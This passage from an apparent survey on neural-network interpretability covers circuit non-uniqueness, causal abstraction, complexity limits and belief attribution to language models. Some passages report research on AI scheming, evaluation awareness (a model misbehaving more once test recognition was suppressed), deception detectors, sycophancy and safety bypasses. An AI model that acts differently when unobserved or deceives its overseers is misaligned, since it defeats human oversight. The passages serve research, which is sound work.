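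Maxime Méloux and colleagues in Grenoble looked for the same problem in trained networks that computed Boolean functions (functions from 0s and 1s to 0 or 1). The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to start from an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Grenoble team's finding that different circuits, interpretations and matches with algorithms could all meet the field's criteria at once. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers required circuits to be minimal as well as faithful.

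Some of this variety is harmless. A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 can have one hidden unit that computes OR and another that computes AND. The output unit then fires when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off. Someone could equally treat "off" as the OR unit's meaningful state and say that the unit detects the absence of both inputs. Each hidden unit can be read in either way, which gives four readings, but they are all the same explanation in different notation.

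A different network might compute the same function by combining "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁" with OR. We can't tell the two networks apart from their outputs, but we can from their hidden activations, which also distinguished the Clock network from the Pizza network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the idea into a definition. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error, D. The score of an explanation e is

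L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest score, not counting differences the researcher has agreed to ignore, such as notation. Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends on the questions as well as the network.

This partly answers people who say that different purposes call for different explanations. An engineer who wants to change one behaviour and an auditor who wants to predict failures can reasonably ask different questions and get different explanations. But once they have fixed their questions, the evidence determines which explanation is best, though sometimes there is a tie. If some explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can't break a tie, because it can only let more explanations pass. Adding harder questions can reduce the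 number that pass, as Bushnaq and colleagues did by leaving supposedly unimportant pieces partly on.

### Many circuits in language models

Researchers at Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When they removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91%. The 18 neurons matter, but a smaller group or a completely different one might have had the same effect.

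In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested this on three smaller models with two-step questions of the same kind. For each question a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to try them all.

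Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. A smaller subset was usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

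Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, having chosen the line between small and large leads after seeing one model's results.

Two subsets with no neuron in common can still reflect the same mechanism. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 3.5 points, and replacing any of the 12 neurons lowers this lead by 1 point. If the effects add up, replacing any four neurons is enough to reverse the preference. This gives 495 smallest subsets, many pairs of which share no neuron, but the same addition explains them all. Yavuz's measurements roughly fit this pattern. Adding up the effects of single neurons, and scaling the total down somewhat, typically accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

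Makou and colleagues found something similar with larger circuits. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to predict D after A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were, and used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits from five models. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also built small networks that used two different methods, and their tests detected the difference. The circuits for the copying task therefore seem to be different partial descriptions of one mechanism.

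*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits obtained through different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. When circuits differ in this way, the one a researcher reports depends partly on the choice of method, even if the report doesn't mention it.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. This is largely because a model's connections have so many possible subsets. Even thirty removable connections, far fewer than a real model has, form about a billion subsets. If the subsets' effects on the output fall into a million distinguishable levels, each level contains more than a thousand subsets on average. Small differences within a level don't change the answer as long as the favoured token has a clear lead.

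### Noise and false discoveries

Some of the disagreement between circuits comes from unreliable measurement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for a circuit on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset, for three language tasks and three models. They compared circuits by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which is about what two circuits of 25 connections would score if they shared 18.

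The choice of settings could matter even more. In one task, changing how the program combined scores and how it altered activations produced a circuit whose overlap with a typical one was only 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

They caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. A noisy method would return different circuits even if only one were correct, and more data or better estimates might make the results converge. Under resampling, their average circuit also disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs, so much of the variety was among explanations that did not work well. The enumeration of tiny networks is better evidence against uniqueness because it involved no sampling.

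Interpretability methods can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. The title *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many there were.

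The paper describes a similar test on the language model BERT. A simple classifier predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of each layer, and did much better than chance on every layer. But when the researchers repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters, the classifier did not do reliably better on any layer of the trained model than on the copies. Random layers preserve information about the words, so the classifier's success was not evidence that training had taught BERT's layers anything about sentiment. Running the same analysis on a random network takes little compute and catches many errors of this kind.

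### Matching a network with an algorithm

A researcher who says that a network carries out an algorithm needs to state what would make that true. The most developed answer is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for the field. Under this standard, the network and the algorithm must respond in the same way when someone changes corresponding parts of them.

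One standard task is to decide, given four items, whether the first pair match, whether the second pair match, and whether those two answers agree. An algorithm might store the answer for each pair and then compare the two answers. For "cat, cat, dog, fox", the stored answers are yes and no, so the output is no. For "owl, bee, ant, ant", the answer for the first pair is no.

Suppose a researcher copies the first-pair answer from the second run into the first. The stored answers become no and no, so the algorithm's output changes to yes. If certain activations in the network hold the first-pair answer, copying them from the second run into the first should also change the network's output to yes. Researchers call this kind of copying an interchange intervention. They score a proposed match by the share of interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

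The researcher also has to say which activations correspond to which variable. In the strictest version, each variable has a separate group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that looser versions can show that the two systems agree under corresponding interventions without showing where the network represents each variable.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations h with a reversible function φ, swap some of the transformed numbers, and transform the result back:

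h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

Most studies only let φ rotate or reflect the space of activations, and so assume that the network stores each variable along fixed directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this assumption.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the restriction and proved that causal abstraction then becomes trivial. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

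- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Each layer can still lead to any of the outputs.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since a layer's activations identify the input, an unlimited φ can in effect look up the input, calculate whatever the algorithm would have stored, and write it into the transformed numbers. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can select activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. In that case, φ implements the algorithm, and the network only supplies a unique code for each input.

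*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the problem to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that under a naive definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Many philosophers assumed that stricter requirements, such as matching causes as well as states, would prevent this. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that a causal requirement helps little if any translation between the two systems is allowed.

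Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi then gave it to someone, and must supply the name "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible φ, it matched randomly initialised models of every size they tried, with perfect scores on the swaps. It still matched the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters after training, though less well, and those models never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these matches, because it assumes that the network works.

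The theorem establishes that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data. When the researchers trained φ on some names and tested it on others, the match broke down. Testing a match on unfamiliar material is therefore a good way to detect a φ that has memorised facts about particular names.

Restricting φ to rotations and reflections also helps. In a model with 410 million parameters, the score with this restriction rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an elaborate φ scored almost perfectly from the start. The restriction therefore looks sensible, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify the intuition formally. The restricted search will miss anything the network stores in a more complicated way. A more flexible search might find it, but might also find things the network doesn't use.

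### Problems that take too long to solve

Even if there is a best circuit, finding it may be impractical. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible subsets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That rules out checking every subset, as Yavuz did for 12 neurons, but a more efficient search might be able to skip most of them.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that for many versions of the circuit discovery problem, no search can be efficient in every case, assuming P does not equal NP, as is widely believed. A search is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their results concern multilayer perceptrons, such as the feed-forward parts of a transformer.

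| What the researcher wants to find | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on its own | NP-complete | Harder still |
| A set of limited size whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A working circuit with at least one part known to be essential | Efficient | Not known |

NP-complete problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Anyone can check a proposed circuit for one input by running it on that input. A circuit meant to work for every input is harder to check as well as to find, since 100 on-off inputs have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values. This may help explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

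The problem remains hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. For the smallest circuit, no efficient method can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of the minimum the user chooses. The problem is also intractable for shallow networks.

The problem in the last row of the table is much easier. A researcher can switch neurons off one at a time until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The remaining circuit works, and the restored neuron is essential to it. The circuit may also contain useless neurons, because the search stopped before reaching them. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal. They think ACDC, a popular automatic method, sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding these circuits.

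The easier search also doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. In the network where A and B both copy X, switching off A first leaves B as the circuit, and vice versa. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) doesn't require circuits to be minimal, because finding minimal ones is intractable, and it acknowledges that its circuits are not unique.

These theorems concern the worst case. They guarantee that any efficient method will fail on some networks, but networks trained on language may not be among them. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems with SAT solvers, programs that exploit regularities in the problems that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate the one-input versions into a form these programs accept.

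They also concede that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the experiments so far suggest otherwise. That evidence is weaker than the proofs because it consists largely of existing methods producing unfaithful or inconsistent circuits, and noisy scores could cause the same failures. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks to support their worst-case theorem about input scores, and the theory of circuit search needs similar tests.

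Some useful questions about a network are easy to answer, even in theory. Finding the neurons that respond strongly to every text in one set and weakly to every text in another takes little time, because a researcher only has to record and compare activations. Most work on labelling neurons is of this kind. The hard problems include finding which neurons are jointly enough to produce an answer.

### What a short explanation has to leave out

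The last limit would apply even to someone with unlimited computing power. A Boolean function of five inputs gives an output of 0 or 1 for each of 2⁵ = 32 combinations of inputs, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such functions. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible 10-bit explanations, so in any language they can identify at most 1,024 functions, or about one in every 4.2 million. Covering every function requires explanations of up to 32 bits, which is as long as the full table of outputs.

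*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a general proof of Rudin's point that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. It measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a much shorter explanation were right about every input, it would yield a program shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

A wrong output for one input may not matter, however. Suppose each of the 1,024 ten-bit codes stands for a five-input function chosen at random. For any given function, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the coded functions matches it on 24 or more of the 32 input combinations. Ten bits are therefore usually enough to get three quarters of the outputs right, although they are far too few to describe most functions exactly.

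Most of the 4.3 billion functions have no short, exact summary like "output 1 if at least three inputs are 1". But the functions that people care about aren't typical, and training doesn't choose functions at random. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 227,000 parameters, yet the formula for its scores fits on one line. *The Limits of AI Explainability* proves that the more compressible a function is, the simpler an explanation can be for the same error. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be. A language model is unlikely to be as compressible as the addition network, because it stores many unrelated facts.

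An extremely complex system can be very close to a simple one. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves this by taking a simple system and slightly changing the probabilities it gives to two very complicated outputs. An exact description of the new system would have to include those outputs, which can make it arbitrarily long, but the description of the original system is still almost exactly right for the new one.

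Scientists often accept this kind of approximation. Newton's law of gravitation gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong and is still good enough to plan most space flights. But a low average error doesn't show where the errors are. An explanation of a language model could be right about all but one prompt in a million, and that one prompt could contain a phrase that bypasses the model's safety training. A safety auditor needs an explanation that covers that prompt, even if a less complete one is enough for someone who wants to know roughly how the model does arithmetic.

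## When does a cognitive theory count as an explanation of a generative system?

Rosenbloom doubts that explaining learned parameters after training can make up for their disorder. Even a successful explanation, he writes, "at best provides a cognitive theory of the generative theory". He treats a trained system as a theory of the mind, so an explanation of the system is a theory about that theory.

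The remark contains three claims: the explanation is a second theory, separate from the system; this theory may be lawful even if the system is not; and finding it leaves the system unchanged. All three are true of the formula for addition on a circle that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network. The formula is coherent and general, and finding it changed none of the network's parameters.

The words "at best" don't follow from any of this. In Rosenbloom's paper, a cognitive theory is one built mainly from symbols, such as rules. Nearly every human-readable explanation is cognitive in that sense, so "at best" rules out very little. More usually, a cognitive theory is one that explains behaviour by beliefs, goals, memory or reasoning. In that sense "at best" is false, because the circle formula includes none of these and explains the network better than a description of its beliefs would.

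Rosenbloom is right that the second theory doesn't repair the first. A good description of Llama is not a readable theory of the mind. But it can show that the content was more orderly than it looked, as the circle formula did. In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) go further and require the second theory. They want every theory of human or animal cognition to include both a working model that performs the same tasks as the people or animals and a reduction of that model to simpler principles that explain why it succeeds.

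### Explaining a gas without following its molecules

A litre of air holds about 25 billion trillion molecules, and nobody tracks them. The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, using a constant R:

PV = nRT

Heating air in a sealed, rigid bottle from 20 °C to 50 °C raises its absolute temperature from 293 to 323 kelvin, so its pressure rises by about 10%.

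For most purposes this explains the rise better than a complete record of the collisions would. The record would show molecules hitting the walls harder, but not that almost any other arrangement of them at that temperature would have produced the same pressure, which is why the law leaves the details out.

Temperature also corresponds to something inside the gas, the average energy of the molecules' motion, though no single molecule has a temperature. And physicists know that the law fails when molecules are crowded, because it treats them as points that don't attract one another. For one mole of carbon dioxide in half a litre at 27 °C, it predicts a pressure of about 49 atmospheres, more than a fifth too high.

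Such a theory may not exist for a network. The gas law works because molecules are nearly alike and their differences average out, whereas a small change to one parameter of the threshold unit turned AND into OR. Carvalho and Lampinen concede that some complex systems have no abstract explanation, and mention chaotic dynamics as one possible obstacle. Only experiments can show whether a language model has a summary quantity comparable to the temperature of a gas.

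### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites his example of a cash register. The machine adds because shoppers expect the order of their items not to affect the bill, and addition has this property.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Network that adds on a circle |
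|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Totalling prices | Finding the remainder of a + b |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, with carrying | Points on circles, combined by formulas for angles |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or electronic circuits | Neurons and weight matrices |

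An explanation at one level leaves the others open, as the Clock and Pizza networks show: they solve the same problem by different steps.

Ku and colleagues apply the levels to language models and start at the top level, because people wrote the training objective and understand it. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. GPT-4 did count letters more reliably when the answer was 30 than when it was 29. Ku and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with an ideal reasoner when the match is poor, because the deviations show what needs explaining at a lower level.

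Researchers can easily apply the levels to the wrong thing. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, the earlier *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) took the algorithmic level to be the learning algorithm and the implementation level to be choices such as the network's architecture. That explains how training works, but not what method a particular network has learned. Much less is known about these learned methods, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that work on the algorithmic and implementation levels is still far from explaining everything large language models do.

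Success at the top level is also weak evidence about the levels below. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) attributes this warning to linguists who doubt that language models can explain how people process sentences. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies the warning to people. Someone's judgments may fit Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, even if nothing like the rule operates in their head.

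Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the two lower levels are hard to separate in neural networks. In the Pizza network, for example, the function that sets negative totals to zero doubles the angle, even though it looks like an implementation detail. Explanations by beliefs and goals mostly avoid this difficulty because they belong near the top level. They describe what a system is trying to achieve and what information it has, without specifying how it works out what to do.

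### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of such explanations. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Following the currents in the computer's circuits (the physical stance) or working through its program (the design stance) would take far too long.

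Philosophers disagree about what follows when it is useful to describe an AI system as an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats such descriptions as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. People see intentions even in simple moving shapes, so the ease of describing a system as having intentions is poor evidence that it has them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), by contrast, holds that if describing AI systems as agents is useful, that is at least good evidence that they are agents.

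Whichever side is right, an attribution that would fit any behaviour explains nothing. Attributions of beliefs and desires can easily have this flaw, because we can always make a different desire fit the same behaviour by also assuming a different belief. In an example from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a person who wants an ice cream cone won't take it if they think it is a tube of axle grease. Similarly, a chatbot's bad advice is consistent both with wanting to help and believing the advice was good, and with wanting to mislead and knowing it was bad.

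Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, guard against this by fixing in advance how a belief has to show itself. In one of their settings, a model reads a patient's details and answers 16 separate prompts about chronic kidney disease. Some prompts ask how likely the disease is, some ask whether to test for it, and some offer bets. The researchers suppose that one number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. If p is the probability of a "yes" to one of the decisions, they require that

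ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z)), with β > 0

A stronger belief in the disease must therefore always make "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, they point out, a single number could encode any behaviour. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with unrestricted translations between networks and algorithms.

They then estimated z from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable of nine models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. So "believes" is a useful word for what strong models do with questions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder claim only this, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

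### What would happen if something changed

It is possible to predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy predicted the movements of the planets well but didn't explain their physical causes, as *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes.

On James Woodward's account of causation, as summarized in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. An explanation, on this view, shows what would have happened if something had been different. The gas law is explanatory in this sense because it gives the pressure that would result from halving the volume.

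Millière and Buckner themselves favour mechanistic explanations, which identify a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the behaviour. They contrast these with explanations that only place an event under a general law. By the mechanistic standard, the gas law would be incomplete until someone added a description of the molecules. Woodward's requirement suits higher-level theories better, because a person can change the volume of a gas, or the goal stated in a prompt, without singling out any molecule or neuron.

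They also describe a "Re-description Fallacy", which they attribute to people who dismiss language models as systems that predict tokens or multiply matrices. Those descriptions are true, but they don't settle what causes a model's answers. People who credit models with minds can make the same mistake just as easily. If the only evidence that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia is that it says "Canberra", then citing the belief repeats the answer in other words. The belief begins to explain something if it also predicts where the model will send a tourist who wants to see the Australian parliament, and if changing whatever stores the belief alters both answers.

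Finding the relevant information inside a model is not enough either, because the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

### The chess program that brought its queen out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program represented that thought.

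Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several programs that would fit the remark. A different change would keep the queen back in each.

| What the program does | Why the queen comes out | What would keep it back |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a goal of using its highest-rated piece | The queen has the highest rating | Rating another piece higher |
| Considers minor pieces first and wants aggressive moves | Few early moves are aggressive enough, so the search reaches the queen | Asking for less aggression in the opening |
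| Fights for the centre with poor tactics | Good opponents leave no other way to protect the knights | A weaker opponent |
| Follows the rule "if it is early, bring out the queen" | The rule requires it | Deleting the rule |

Against good opponents, the designer's remark predicts the behavior of all four programs equally well. It also supports one sort of intervention, since an opponent will benefit from attacking the queen. It is much less useful to a programmer who has to correct the fault, and could easily mislead them, because neither the program that has a preference for aggressive moves nor the one with poor tactics contains a preference about when to move the queen. Cummins says that when the fault is poor tactics, the goal of bringing out the queen is really the opponent's.

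According to Cummins, even the explicit rule is not a belief. The program carries out its rule as a rubber band stretches when pulled, without believing that it should. A representation counts as a belief only if the system can use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in light of evidence. The program can do roughly this with its representation of the pieces' positions, but not with its own rules.

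This is stricter than Dennett's standard, and the difference matters in practice. If a chatbot flattered people because it believed that flattery helped them, evidence of harm ought to change its behaviour, but the same evidence might have no effect if training had merely made flattering replies more likely. Discussing a feature in a Claude model that researchers labelled "sycophancy", Chalmers (2025) makes the related point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

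### Block's lookup table

Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything a person could type at each point in an hour-long conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

Nobody could build this machine, because 10,000 possible remarks at each of 25 turns would mean preparing 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. Kimi K3 has under 3 × 10¹² parameters, so it can't be a table of this kind. The example is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks prediction is enough for explanation, because Aunt Bertha's beliefs would predict the machine's replies very well even though the machine contains no beliefs.

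The machine even responds properly to persuasion. If Aunt Bertha thinks it will rain and someone tells her the forecast has changed, she will give different advice about umbrellas, washing and the garden. The machine will too, because its programmers prepared for that remark. The difference appears only when someone alters the inside. Editing the machine's stored reply about the umbrella doesn't change its advice about the washing.

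Language models fall somewhere in between by this test. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a middle layer of a model until the model said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". One edit changed several related answers, which no single edit to the table could do. But it didn't change another answer that would probably have changed in a person who came to believe the tower was in Rome.

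McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the table needn't come from people writing replies. Someone with a computational model of a mind could, in principle, convert it into a table automatically, much as software already rewrites programs to make them faster. Anyone who credits the model with mental states, such as beliefs, should then credit the table with them too. This may be right about intelligence, but the beliefs would then explain why the table has the entries it has, while each reply would still come from looking up an entry.

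The same could happen with a language model. People wrote most of the training text, so their beliefs partly explain the model's answers. A cognitive theory can therefore describe those people correctly and still be wrong about the model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 described how people add, not how the model does.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that linguistic behaviour, rather than inner processing, shows that the machine in Block's example lacks intelligence. The machine certainly has one visible limit, because it runs out of replies when the hour is up. Someone who took it for Aunt Bertha would expect it to carry on.

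### Four conditions

These cases suggest four conditions for a cognitive theory to explain a generative system:

1. It predicts behaviour other than the behaviour that suggested it.
2. It says what would change if someone altered the input or the inside of the system.
3. Its terms correspond to something inside the system, possibly spread over many parts.
4. It says where it fails.

| Theory | Predicts new behaviour | Supports intervention | Corresponds to something inside | Says where it fails |
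|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circle formula for modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| "It thinks it should get its queen out early" | Yes | For an opponent | In some programs | No |
| Aunt Bertha's beliefs, for Block's machine | For an hour | Only through what people type | No | No |
| Degrees of belief, as Smolin and Wilder measure them | Yes, in capable models | Only through the prompt | Not tested | Partly |

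The last two rows are uncomfortably alike, because a purely behavioural test could not distinguish a capable language model from Block's machine. The best reason to think they differ is that no model is large enough to store the machine's lookup table.

Correspondence is the most disputed condition. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* discusses a rule from the philosophers Craver and Kaplan, which requires an explanatory model to map onto the mechanism it explains. A model that only relates inputs to outputs fails this test. The paper also allows that the rule may be too strict, and describes a looser version in which the internal structures need not be identical. Some looseness is necessary because a belief need not correspond to a single neuron, just as a temperature does not correspond to a single molecule.

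How closely a theory must correspond to a model's internals depends on what it claims. The prediction that GPT-4 would count better when the answer was 30 came from the training objective, so it didn't require a part of GPT-4 that favors common numbers. But a claim that a model planned to deceive someone is about what produced a particular action, so it is false if nothing inside the model functioned as a plan.

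The condition about failure stops people from rescuing a theory every time it goes wrong. Ku and colleagues use the distinction between competence, meaning what a system can do, and performance, meaning what it does on one occasion. A model may fail a test because of the question's wording, even though it could have passed. This excuse is fair if there is separate evidence for it, which Millière and Buckner ask for. If people could use it without such evidence, no result could count against the theory.

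### Reading out a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes examining a system's internals to find beliefs and goals. The aim is to produce a "thought log" that lists the most important ones as they occur. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

To explain a generative system, a cognitive theory would need more than a list of active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The theory would also need to distinguish beliefs from goals. If a system represents a group of people as often failing to get loans, that may be a belief about what happens or a goal to bring it about.

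To decide what an internal state represents, Chalmers considers information (what the state correlates with in the world) and use (what the state makes the system do). A network trained on the board game Othello meets both criteria fairly well. Researchers trained a detector to read from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, which they could do because they knew the real board position. When they changed the activations from black to white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. Nobody has a list of correct answers for a chatbot's goals, and Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to them.

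Some people object that an AI system has no mind and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers answers with a less demanding notion, in which even a thermostat represents one temperature and aims at another. A better objection is that a full account of the algorithm would make beliefs unnecessary. Chalmers grants that such an account will often predict better, but people may be unable to follow it, it may not give them the system's reasons, and it can miss generalisations. This is a good reply if the system does have the beliefs, for the same reason that the gas law improves on a record of collisions. For example, two networks with different parameters can have the same goal, and neither set of parameters would show that they share it.

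A thought log would still omit some things an opponent would want to know. If a chess program brought its queen out early because of poor tactics, the log would not include this tendency, because no state of the program represents bringing the queen out early.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry that researchers are too quick to use mental vocabulary when they claim that AI systems scheme against people. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took such signs as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim might also have just kept signing until he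 got a treat.

Summerfield and colleagues therefore advise against crediting a system with a complex mental process when a simpler one would explain the same behaviour. A model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations may not know when it is being tested itself, just as an image classifier can recognise indoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The advice is sound, and it suggests that better evidence would link recognising tests to the model's own behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaved more after researchers subtracted the direction associated with recognising tests.

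Their comparison of a model with an actor is harder to answer. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly may have no wish to hurt anyone, and we can learn little from the performance about how the actor behaves at home. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem, noting that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

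A cognitive theory therefore has to say whether it describes the parameters, a role or a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder measured part of the difference by having two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before, though the parameters never changed. So a claim such as "the model thinks this player is the werewolf" can be true in one conversation and false in another that began with the same evidence.

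## What have cognitive theories of language models predicted, and where do they fail?

If a claim about a model's beliefs can be true in one conversation and false in the next, a more general theory has to start from something all conversations share, and training is the obvious candidate. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) borrowed this approach from biology in *Embers of Autoregression*. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, while scrub jays depend much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only this could correctly predict that nutcrackers would do better on tests of spatial memory. McCoy and colleagues asked what they could predict in the same way about a system trained to guess the next word of internet text.

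### Ciphers and probable sentences

Their main prediction follows from Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text well has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how common the output is in general. It shouldn't matter for a task with only one right answer, such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. But a model's estimate of the other factor is never perfect. Suppose the right answer is a rare sentence, and the model rates the coded message as 0.9 likely under that sentence and 0.01 likely under an ordinary but wrong one. If the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common, the model will favor it by about 11 to 1.

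McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to decode probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and the probability of the input to affect accuracy less than the probability of the output.

To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site and replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. Shuffling the result gave a third, very improbable set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" ended up as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are some of GPT-4's scores:

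| Task | Easier case | Accuracy | Harder case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
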